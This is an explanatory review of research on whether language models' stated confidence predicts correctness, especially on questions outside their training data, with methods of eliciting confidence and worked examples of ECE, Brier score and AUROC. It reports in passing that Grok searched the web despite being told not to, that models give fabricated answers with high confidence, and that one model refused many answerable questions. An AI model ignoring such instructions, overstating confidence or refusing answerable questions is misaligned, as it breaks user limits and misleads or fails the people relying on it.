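# Does a language model's stated confidence predict whether it is right on questions outside its training data?

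## Stated confidence and the questions a model has no data for

A large language model, a computer program that produces text, will usually give a confidence figure with a factual answer if the user asks for one. This figure is its stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized or self-reported confidence. About nine in ten answers given with 90% confidence should be right. Whether this holds is least clear when the model has no data on the question, for instance because the event happened after its training data was collected.

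Spain beat Argentina 1-0 in the men's football World Cup final on 19 July 2026 (PBS News, *PHOTOS*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 has a stated training cutoff of September 2024 (Qian, Wang and colleagues, *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, 2026). A user could switch web search off and ask GPT-5 for the winning score, with a confidence from 0 to 100%. The model may decline, or it may reply "2-1, 70%", which is wrong, or "1-0, 70%", which is right and which it could guess because 1-0 is a common score in football.

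An engineer's paper, *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, describes a closely related test. It asked four models for the winning score in the last game of the season, for eight sports leagues and five seasons, and told them to use only their training. For games after the training cutoff, at most sixteen per model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave a score 69% of the time, xAI's Grok 4.2 Fast 31%, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 13%, and OpenAI's ChatGPT-5-mini never. Grok searched the web on three of its questions despite the instruction. Excluding those three, every answer was wrong except one from Gemini, which the engineer put down to luck because the same reply gave the wrong losing team, losing score and series result. Each question also asked for a confidence figure, but the engineer did not use these figures, so the paper doesn't show whether the model was more confident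 in the correct answer than in the wrong ones.

With search off, a model answers using only its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of text across a huge collection of documents. It does not use the documents again after training. To answer a question, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, picks one, and repeats. If the question is about the score of a final, the thousands of match reports in the training data make some pairs of small numbers likely, whether or not a report of that particular match was among them.

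In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model had learned what birthdays look like but not this one, and in three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn.

Their paper also gives a lower bound on such errors. For facts that follow no pattern, a model that has had only its first round of training should err at a rate of at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because when many facts of a kind appear only once, many others probably never appear at all. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or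 "I don't know". Under that scoring, even a guess at a birthday with a one-in-365 chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

### Five kinds of missing knowledge

"Outside the training data" covers at least five situations, and a right answer is possible in only some of them. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) analyses the replies of fourteen models to EHQ-3000, a test that covers four of these situations with 750 questions each. The last column of the table below gives the share of replies that were both correct and unhedged.

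| What is missing | Example | Can an answer be correct? | Correct, unhedged replies in EHQ-3000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event after the training cutoff | The score of the 2026 World Cup final, for a model with data up to 2024 | Yes, by luck or by forecasting | 4.8% |
| A fact too rare for the model to have learned | The winning score in a Finnish women's basketball final | Yes, if the model learned it after all, or by luck | 23.6% |
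| A person or work that somebody invented | The career of Michael Batkin, a made-up man | No | 0%, by design |
| Information withheld from a supplied document | The price in a contract with the price blacked out | Only by coincidence, which the test does not credit | 0%, by design |
| Something nobody can answer | The name of the first person to set foot in the Americas | No answer exists to check against | Not in the test |

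An event after the cutoff may be entirely new, with no trace in the training data, or it may change a fact for which the data contain an old answer. A model with data up to 2024 that names Argentina as the holder of the World Cup is repeating something that was true, so high confidence is reasonable. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models decline to answer when they should, treats questions with such outdated answers as unanswerable. Some later events are also easy to predict. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) wanted questions for *LLMLagBench* that no model could answer before the news broke, so they checked some 8,400 machine-written candidates by hand and kept 1,713. They rejected one that asked for the 2021 date of Cinco de Mayo, a holiday that always falls on 5 May.

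Rare facts are the least certain category, because obscurity makes it less likely that a model has a fact but doesn't rule it out. In the engineer's test, five of eight runs gave no score for the Finnish women's league in any season, and the three runs that did give scores got them all wrong. In EHQ-3000, by contrast, nearly a quarter of the replies about obscure facts were correct and unhedged.

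Michael Batkin is a made-up person used in Anthropic's research on its model Claude. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude at first declined to answer a question about him, but stopped refusing when the researchers activated internal signals of familiarity. Because Batkin doesn't exist, any biographical detail a model gives about him is false, even if the model expresses low confidence in it.

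A blacked-out contract poses a different problem because the gap is in the text the model is given, so the model has to detect it by reading. Şenol and colleagues found that models that scored well on invented subjects also tended to score well on later events and obscure facts, but they detected no relation between any of these scores and the scores on withheld information. With fourteen models, they could have missed a moderate relation.

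Some questions cannot be answered by anyone, however well informed. Kirichenko and colleagues define them as questions that have no documented, commonly agreed answer and would stay unanswerable even with more detail. Such a question can later become one about an event that happened after a model's training data was collected. On 18 July 2026, nobody could know who would win the World Cup. Two days later, anyone with a newspaper could find out, but a model with older data still could not know.

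### Training cutoffs and other clues to what a model has seen

Outsiders rarely know which documents a model was trained on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores developers on what they disclose, lists training data among the topics companies are most opaque about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Researchers therefore have to infer that a fact is missing from the training data, based on its date, its rarity or the way they built the question.

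The most common clue that a question falls outside a model's training data is the date of the events it asks about. Developers collect text up to some point, train on it, and release the model months later. The training cutoff is the date after which, according to the developer, the data contain little or nothing. Pęzik and colleagues found that the knowledge of several models fades in two steps rather than ending at a single date, possibly because a later phase of training added a smaller amount of newer text. Qian and colleagues point out that a cutoff describes the data rather than what the model retained. When measured, a model's knowledge can end well before the stated date. Some developers publish no cutoff. For DeepSeek V4, Şenol and colleagues chose 31 January 2026 as a cautious upper limit and used only later events. The release date is a hard limit for a model that anyone can download,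 but a weaker one for a model that runs only on its vendor's servers.

The engineer used the number of Google results for each league as a rough proxy for rarity, and accuracy dropped in the least-covered leagues. However, a page count is a poor measure of how widely any single fact is covered. Constructed questions give the strongest evidence that information is missing, because a researcher can check that nobody has an invented name and knows that a line deleted from a document is gone. Even so, Şenol and colleagues present their classification as a set of rules for including questions, not as a measure of what any model knows. A model's answers do not show whether a question was classified correctly, since a right answer may be a guess and models also get familiar things wrong.

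### Answers, qualified answers and abstentions

A model without the relevant knowledge can answer outright ("Spain won 2-1"), qualify its answer ("Possibly 2-1, but I have no record of the match"), or abstain (decline to answer). An outright answer from such a model is a fabricated answer, even if it happens to be right.

A reported abstention rate depends a good deal on how a study defines abstention and who or what labels the replies. Kirichenko and colleagues count any reply that refrains from answering directly, including one that voices uncertainty or adds caveats, so their count includes many replies that others would call qualified answers. Şenol and colleagues label qualified answers, or hedges, separately from abstentions and then add the two together in a score for restraint. Their results suggest that people are better than simple software at telling the classes apart. Two human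 coders disagreed on only 25 of 560 replies. The automatic classifier that produced the published scores reached an agreement with the human labels of 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it did particularly badly on hedges. Agreement rose to 0.67 when hedges and abstentions were merged.

How often a model declines to answer is also a poor measure of how much it doesn't know. Pęzik and colleagues told every model to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. For events after the last measured drop in accuracy, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused or evaded 95% of the questions and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 32%. Claude Sonnet 4 also refused 29% of the questions about the earliest period, where its answers were best. Training can change how often a model abstains without adding or removing any facts. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models with extra training in step-by-step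 reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than their counterparts without it.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared how strongly ten models leaned towards answering and towards abstaining just before the first word of the reply. The balance differed clearly between answerable and unanswerable questions, so the models contained some information about whether a question was answerable. They still leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models. The models were fairly small, and the questions concerned unknowable matters and incomplete documents, so the figure may not apply to recent events or obscure facts.

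### Two questions about the number

A user might first want stated confidence to serve as a warning by falling when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Someone who has to use at least some of the answers the model gives without that knowledge also needs its confidence to be higher for the right answers than for the wrong ones.

A model's confidence can drop on questions it has no data for without separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on finals it has data for, then answers 100 questions about later finals and gets five right. If it reports 5% on all 100, the drop is a clear warning and calibration (the agreement between confidence and the share of correct answers) is perfect, but the figure doesn't help a user find the five right answers. If it instead reports 95% on those five and 90% on the rest, discrimination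 (the degree to which right answers get higher figures than wrong ones) is perfect, but there is no drop to warn the user, and one who accepts any answer at 90% or above will accept 95 wrong scores.

People's confidence also tends to exceed their accuracy, most of all on hard questions, though they often underrate themselves on easy ones. Psychologists call these patterns the overconfidence effect and the hard–easy effect. Some psychologists attribute much of the hard–easy effect to the choice of questions and the limits of the rating scale.

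What a test can measure depends on why the model lacks the knowledge. When the subject is invented or information is withheld, no answer counts as right, so the test can show only whether the model signals its ignorance with low confidence. Şenol and colleagues note that calibration in these cases depends on how low the average confidence is on false answers. Questions about events after training yield a few right answers, but higher confidence is justified when a model predicts a win for a strong favourite than when it guesses an exact score. If confidence does separate right from wrong answers on such questions, it may be tracking how predictable the event was. Obscure facts probably give the fairest test of whether confidence separates right from wrong answers, since they yield many of both, although some of the right ones will come from models that had learned the fact.

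## Ways of asking a model how confident it is

A model's stated confidence depends partly on how the prompt is written. Researchers have asked for confidence in at least six ways. They often compare the result with how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly, which involves no self-report. The table gives a sample prompt for each method, using a question about the 2026 World Cup final.

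| Method | Sample prompt | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Number with the answer | "What was the score? Give your best guess and the chance, from 0 to 100%, that it is right." | An answer and a figure in one reply |
| Number in a second turn | After the model has answered: "From 0 to 100%, how likely is your answer to be right?" | A figure for an answer already given |
| Rating before any answer | "From 0 to 100%, how likely are you to get this question right? Do not answer it yet." | A figure for the question, with no answer attached |
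| P(True) | "Someone proposes 1-0. Is that true or false?" | The probability that the model assigns to the word "true" |
| Word scale | "Give your best guess and call it almost certain, likely, about even, unlikely or almost hopeless." | A phrase that the researcher turns into a number |
| Several candidates | "Give four possible scores and the chance that each is right." | Four answers and four figures |
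| Repeated-answer agreement | "What was the score?", asked several times in separate chats | The share of answers that match |

### From token probabilities to stated numbers

Early work mostly measured a model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the tokens, or text fragments, it wrote. By 2023, however, users could not see these probabilities for many commercial chat models, and there were signs that training on human feedback made the probabilities less reliable. So in *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked five chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to state a probability with each answer.

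Stated confidence was often better calibrated than the model's answer probabilities. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE, roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for answer probabilities. The advantage was much less consistent for Llama 2. Tian and colleagues had no access to token probabilities for most of the commercial models, so they estimated answer probabilities by asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer came up. For those models, they were therefore comparing stated confidence with a form of repeated-answer agreement.

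Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found less encouraging results in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, which tested five models on arithmetic, common sense, law and ethics, among other subjects. Stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and was well above the models' accuracy. GPT-4 did best, but its average AUROC was only 0.627. AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. None of the five prompting styles was best for every task and model.

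They also found that when GPT-4 reasoned step by step through school maths problems, it got 93.6% of them right and reported 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was 0.064, which is a good calibration score, but nobody could have used its stated confidence to find the wrong answers.

The two papers are consistent, because a stated figure can be better than the alternative and still be too high. Tian and colleagues themselves measured an ECE of 0.350 for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

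### A number with the answer, or after it

Asking for the answer and the confidence figure together takes only one reply. Its main weakness is that the model may keep giving the same few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that three values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's replies on a scale from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote exactly 100 for 68% of the questions, and it was right on 79% of those.

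The confidence ratings still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with AUROC between 0.74 and 0.88 across six models. For every model, a scale from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers slightly better than the usual 0 to 100. The ratings stayed crowded near the top even when the scale started at 60 instead of 0. The questions covered general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions, so the benefit of the 0 to 20 scale may not extend to events a model has never read about.

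If the researcher asks for the model's confidence in a second turn, the confidence request can vary while the answer stays fixed. A second turn doesn't necessarily improve calibration, though. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, Tian and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.131 with a second turn and 0.068 without one. With a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, the researcher also has to decide whether the model can still see those steps when it rates its confidence, as it could in one condition of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026).

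When a model rates an answer in a second turn, its rating can depend on whose answer it is as well as whether it is right. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when it appeared in the user's message. Xiong and colleagues had tried moving the rating to a separate chat, where the model saw only a "possible answer". Of their prompting styles, this one gave GPT-4 the most consistent improvement.

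Hiding an answer's source from the model doesn't entirely remove the problem. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) inserted answers into the model's reply without telling it where they came from, and let it write only the probability. The five open models they tested, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, rated the correct answer an average of just 5.6 percentage points higher than a plausible wrong one. Both answers got the same probability in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got a higher probability in 22%.

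When a model got a question wrong, it rated its own answer 4.4 points higher than another model's wrong answer. On TriviaQA, switching between two accepted forms of the same correct answer changed the rating by 11 points. The higher-rated form was much closer to what the models tended to write, so the ratings may partly measure how familiar an answer looks.

### A rating before any answer

A confidence rating given before the model answers estimates the chance that it will get the question right, while a rating given afterwards estimates the chance that the answer it gave is right. *CALIBER* (2026) writes the first as P(*c* = 1 | *x*) and the second as P(*c* = 1 | *x*, *z*, *ŷ*), where *x* is the question, *z* is the model's reasoning, *ŷ* is its answer, and *c* equals 1 if the answer is correct.

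Suppose a model with no record of the World Cup final would answer 1-0 half the time and 2-1 the other half, and that the true chances of those scores are 12% and 8%. The model should report 10% confidence, the average of the two, if asked before it answers, and 12% if asked after it has answered 1-0. A researcher who pairs the earlier rating with the eventual answer treats these as the same quantity.

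In principle, the later rating should be more informative because the model has more to go on. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it usually was, mostly by a modest margin, with the largest gains in mathematics. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ratings in six fairly small models. On TriviaQA, whose factual questions leave less to work out, the later rating had the higher AUROC in three models and the earlier one in the other three. For Gemma 2 9B, the earlier rating was clearly better, at 0.742 against 0.592.

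A prompt that asks for confidence before an answer has to stop the model from solving the question first. The prompt in *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asks for the likelihood of success and adds, "Do not solve it at all". Without such an instruction, a model that reasons before replying could work out an answer and rate that instead. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that seeing a solution can change the measured confidence. It asks a small model whether it can solve a maths problem and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". As the model saw more of its own worked solution, the result moved closer to a firm yes or a firm no.

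Researchers often call a model's chance of getting a question right P(IK), the probability that "I know", a term from Kadavath and colleagues (2022). Some measurements called P(IK) are not self-reports. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), P(IK) is the share of 20 sampled answers that match the answer key. This measures how reliably the model retrieves the fact, but not whether it would admit to not knowing it. Other researchers train a small classifier to predict P(IK) from the model's internal activity. Readers therefore need to check whether a reported P(IK) came from asking the model how confident it was.

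### P(True), the verdict on a fixed answer

P(True) also comes from Kadavath and colleagues. The researcher gives the model a question with a proposed answer, asks it to choose between "true" and "false", and reads off the probability of "true". The model never writes a number, so the method avoids its tendency to favour certain numbers. It requires access to token probabilities, or many repeated verdicts to estimate them.

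Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, compared P(True) with stated confidence in nine models. P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.774, and stated confidence averaged 0.629. They also sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and checked whether confidence changed when the meaning did. On this measure, P(True) scored 0.229 and stated confidence scored 0.065, while random confidence values would score 0.091. In one example, Mistral wrongly gave the genre of the television comedy *Amen* as drama, rap, rock or reggae on different attempts, and stated at least 85% confidence in each answer.

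P(True) can still be high for an answer that is plausible but wrong. For example, 1-0 is a plausible score for almost any football final. Some researchers also use the name P(True) for a second-turn rating, where the model writes a number for its confidence in a fixed answer, so two scores labelled P(True) may not be comparable.

### Words and multiple guesses

With a word scale, the model picks a phrase instead of giving a number, and the researcher has to convert the phrase to a number. Tian and colleagues offered phrases from "almost no chance" to "almost certain" and based the conversion on a survey of 123 people on social media, which put "unlikely" at 20%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) prints a range beside each phrase in the prompt, with "unlikely" at 30 to 40%. Printing the ranges shows the model how its answer will be interpreted.

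Tian and colleagues also tried replacing the survey values with the accuracy they observed for each phrase on a separate set of questions. This lowered GPT-4's ECE on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, from 0.148 to 0.028. The correction requires similar questions with known answers. Answers the model calls "likely" might be right 80% of the time on school science but at a very different rate on next year's football results.

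A researcher can also let the model hedge in ordinary sentences instead of choosing from a fixed list. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, trained a small program on human ratings to convert such hedges into numbers, then told models to hedge when unsure. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, hedges predicted correctness far better than a stated number for Claude Sonnet 4 (AUROC of 0.818 against 0.492), but worse for GPT-5 (0.528 against 0.723). Tao and colleagues caution that readers interpret hedges differently, and that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%.

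Asking a model for several candidate answers is based on a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 for four guesses instead of one, its expected calibration error (ECE) on SciQ fell from 0.201 to 0.056. On TriviaQA, where one guess was already well calibrated, ECE rose slightly. The method seems to reduce overconfidence more than it improves how well confidence ranks the answers, since GPT-4's ranking score on SciQ dropped a little, from 0.843 to 0.815. The method suits questions such as predicting a football score, where many answers are possible and none deserves 90% confidence. But the model's confidence may fall only because it is divided among four answers, not because the model can better judge whether the top one is right.

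### When the same answer keeps coming back

To measure repeated-answer agreement, a researcher asks the same question several more times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and counts how many of the new answers match the original. If two of three match, agreement is 67%. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday would have scored zero, correctly indicating that the model was guessing. But a model that guesses a score of 1-0 for every final would get 100%, even though it is also guessing.

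Xiong and colleagues found that agreement between repeated answers predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. With GPT-3.5 and five answers per question, using agreement raised average AUROC from 0.564 to 0.730, and on school maths from 0.548 to 0.927. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that stated confidence worked better with newer models on trivia. They gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 TriviaQA questions, and kept 99 after checking the answer key. Each model gave an answer with a confidence figure, rated that answer again in a separate call, and then answered the question three more times.

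| AUROC on 99 TriviaQA questions | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence given with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Confidence in the fixed answer, from a second call | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three further answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Average of agreement and confidence given with the answer | 0.973 | 0.926 |

Agreement did poorly largely because the models repeated their mistakes. All three further answers matched the original wrong answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. These included mistakes about a boxer and the origin of the ambulance. Arithmetic slips probably vary more between attempts than false beliefs do, which may explain why Xiong and colleagues saw such a large gain on maths. Averaging agreement with stated confidence gave no reliable benefit. DeepSeek's second-call ratings were too low, averaging 78% when 91% of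 the answers were right.

Errors in an answer key can make a model look overconfident, because a right answer given with 95% confidence may be marked wrong. Meyer and colleagues read the answers that automatic scoring had marked wrong, 14 from DeepSeek and 12 from Claude, and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Claude's were right. For example, the key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, when he won eight. The researchers also dropped a disputed question about the origin of French fries. These corrections removed about a third of the apparent errors and raised accuracy from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 92% for Claude. Meyer and colleagues did not check the answers marked right, so they would have missed any wrong answer that the key accepted.

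The models made so few errors that one answer could change AUROC substantially. If one of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers moved from the lowest confidence to the highest, its AUROC would fall by about 0.11. The questions were also familiar trivia, and the models got more than 90% of them right. The high AUROC shows that the confidence figure can help identify an occasional gap in knowledge, but it doesn't show that the figure would work on questions where most answers are guesses.

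Meyer and colleagues also had DeepSeek write five claims about each of 20 people and give a confidence figure for each claim. Of the 100 claims, Wikipedia supported 83, contradicted five and did not settle 12. Average confidence was higher for the supported claims (92%) than for the contradicted ones (83%), but a reader who trusted every claim rated above 80% would probably have accepted some of the false ones.

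### Rewording the request

Small changes to the prompt can affect whether a model's confidence in an answer passes a threshold. Meyer and colleagues kept the 99 answers fixed and asked for confidence again in two ways. One prompt reworded the request for the probability that the answer was right. The other asked for the probability that it was wrong, which they subtracted from 100%. The new ratings differed from the original second-call ratings by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold.

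No wording was better for both models. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 but lowered Claude's from 0.959 to 0.927. Claude ran at its default level of randomness, so some of its figures might have changed even with the same prompt.

Xia and colleagues tested seven versions of the confidence request, varying the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 10 or 0 to 100%), the key term ("probability", "confidence" or "certainty") and the format (numbers, phrases or a multiple-choice list of phrases). Their robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of an answer's confidence figures across prompts. Stated confidence scored 0.904, so the standard deviation averaged about 10 percentage points. It was about 5 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 25 for the smallest model, OLMo-7B. For one question about a children's television series, GPT-4o's stated confidence ranged from 5% to 95%.

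When Xia and colleagues reworded only the instruction to answer, stated confidence was the most robust of the three methods, scoring 0.968 against 0.939 for P(True) and 0.916 for token probability. It scored lower than both when they reworded the confidence request itself, a change they did not make for the other two. The models' stated confidence was less consistent between numbers and phrases than between one numerical scale and another, so a study that switches from percentages to words also changes the confidence the models report.

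### What the comparison with token probability depends on

Token probability also varies with the prompt, which complicates the claim that stated confidence beats it. Kim and Kang had each model give an answer and a probability in one reply. They then kept the answer, stated probability and correctness label fixed, and calculated how probable the answer was after different preceding text. They used the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that long answers wouldn't score lower merely because they contain more tokens.

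Across 20 combinations of five models and four sets of questions, when the answer followed only the question, its token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568, well below the 0.702 for stated confidence. When the answer followed the prompt that had produced it, the average rose to 0.757, above that for stated confidence. In eight of the 20 combinations, which measure did better depended on the preceding text, and the differences were too large to attribute to chance. Average token probability also rose from 0.149 to 0.732, so a threshold chosen in one setting would be useless in the other.

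Most of the effect came from the instruction. Telling the model to give a short answer was enough by itself to remove the advantage of stated confidence. Perhaps a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so it gives a one-word answer a low probability even if it has learned the fact. When the models chose from lettered options, where an answer is always a single letter, which measure had the higher AUROC never changed.

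If a token probability will decide whether to show an answer, Kim and Kang recommend measuring it under the prompt that produced the answer. They also want researchers to publish the full prompt, the scoring rule and a ranking measure alongside ECE. Their main tests used small open models and short answers, though the shift also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters.

### Prompts for questions the model may be unable to answer

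Most of these prompts require a best guess, which suits trivia. The prompt in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) requires models to pick the likelier of yes and no even if they are unsure. For an event after the training cutoff, this rule stops the model from saying it doesn't know, which may be the most sensible reply. But the researcher gets a confidence figure for every question, and the model can signal ignorance only by giving a low one. If the prompt allows abstention, the model in effect chooses which questions to leave out. In the engineer's sports test, ChatGPT-5-mini never gave a score for a game after its cutoff, so a researcher would have had no answers to rate.

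A prompt that allows abstention must also specify what confidence number to give when abstaining. "I don't know, 0%" and "I don't know, 100%" can mean the same thing, because the first number may refer to the chance of a right answer and the second to the model's certainty that it doesn't know. Tao and colleagues counted abstentions as zero confidence for AUROC but excluded them for ECE, so their two scores for a model can cover different sets of replies.

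Finally, search has to be off, because otherwise the model may be reporting its confidence in a web page. Telling the model not to search is not enough, since Grok still searched three times in the engineer's test. It is safer to disable search in the software and check the record of each reply for searches.

A researcher could disable search and ask the model, "Do you have any record of this match? Whatever you reply, give your best guess at the score and the chance, from 0 to 100%, that it is exactly right." The researcher then learns whether the model reports having no record of the match, and still gets a confidence figure for every question. But the prompt forces the model to guess when it might otherwise have declined.

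## How to measure whether stated confidence is informative

To score a model's stated confidence, a researcher needs the model's confidence in each answer and a label for whether the answer was right. Most benchmarks supply the labels, but developers rarely publish the scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

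To illustrate what the usual scores measure, suppose a model answers 100 questions, some about familiar facts and some about events after its training cutoff.

| Questions | Number | Stated confidence | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar facts | 60 | 95% on each | 54 | 90% |
| Events after the cutoff | 40 | 85% on each | 4 | 10% |
| All | 100 | 91% on average | 58 | 58% |

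The model's confidence is 10 points lower on the events it has no data for, but its accuracy is 80 points lower. Whether this looks like a success or a failure depends on which score is used.

### Expected calibration error

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

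ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

N is the number of answers, nₖ is the number in group k, aₖ is the share of answers in that group that are right, and cₖ is their average confidence. In the example, ECE is 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.10 − 0.85| = 0.33. The post-cutoff questions account for 0.30 of that.

A flat 58% on all 100 answers would bring ECE to zero, because 58 of them are right.

ECE also depends on how the researcher groups answers by confidence. Suppose a different model states 82% confidence in half its answers, all of which are right, and 98% confidence in the other half, of which 80% are right. If one group covers 80% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so ECE is zero. Splitting that group at 90% raises ECE to 0.18. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of groups.

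### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer, cᵢ, and the outcome, yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A right answer at 95% confidence adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum, while a wrong answer at 85% adds 0.85² = 0.7225. The sum for the 100 answers is 31.65, and dividing by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.3165. The 36 wrong post-cutoff answers contribute 26.01 of the 31.65.

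A model gets the best expected Brier score by reporting the true chance that its answer is right. If that chance is p and the model reports c, the expected penalty is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when c equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. ECE is not one, so the model that always reports 58% can get a perfect ECE.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into reliability − resolution + uncertainty. The formulas below follow *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) and use a for the overall accuracy. The split is exact when all the answers in a group have the same confidence, as they do here.

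| Part | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (cₖ − aₖ)² | 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.75² = 0.2265 |
| Resolution | Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (aₖ − a)² | 0.6 × 0.32² + 0.4 × 0.48² = 0.1536 |
| Uncertainty | a × (1 − a) | 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.2436 |

Reliability measures calibration error, so despite its name, a high value is bad. Resolution is high when accuracy differs a lot between confidence levels. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and equals the Brier score of a model that always reports that accuracy as its confidence.

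This makes uncertainty a natural benchmark. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a useful forecast should have a Brier score below its uncertainty, so resolution has to exceed reliability. The model in the example fails this test because its Brier score of 0.3165 is higher than its uncertainty of 0.2436. Assigning 58% confidence to every answer would give a better score than using the model's stated confidence.

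Its figures are still informative, however. If the researcher replaces 95% with 90% and 85% with 10%, the reliability term falls to zero, resolution stays the same, and the Brier score drops to 0.09. The fit is perfect partly because the researcher chose the new figures after seeing which answers were right, and they might well not hold on new questions.

### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination. To calculate it, the researcher pairs every right answer with every wrong answer and counts the pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence:

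AUROC = (pairs where the right answer is higher + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, identify AUROC as the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney statistic, which statisticians use to compare two groups of measurements. The 58 right and 42 wrong answers in the example make 2,436 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,944 of them, the wrong answer in 24, and 468 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (1,944 + 234) / 2,436, or about 0.89.

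AUROC depends only on the order of the stated confidences, so rescaling them without changing their order leaves it the same, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out. For example, replacing 95% with 90% and 85% with 10% fixes the calibration completely and leaves AUROC at 0.89.

The table keeps the same 100 answers and changes only the confidence that the model reports.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
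|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on familiar facts, 85% on later events | 0.33 | 0.1536 | 0.3165 | 0.89 |
| 90% on familiar facts, 10% on later events | 0 | 0.1536 | 0.0900 | 0.89 |
| 58% on everything | 0 | 0 | 0.2436 | 0.50 |
| 99% on right answers, 98% on wrong ones | 0.42 | 0.2436 | 0.4034 | 1.00 |
| 10% on familiar facts, 90% on later events | 0.80 | 0.1536 | 0.7300 | 0.11 |

The model that reports 99% on right answers and 98% on wrong ones separates them perfectly, but its Brier score is worse than that of the model that reports 58% throughout. The model in the last row has the same resolution as the one in the first, even though it is more confident where it is less accurate. Resolution measures only how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, so a researcher needs AUROC or a plot to see whether accuracy rises with confidence.

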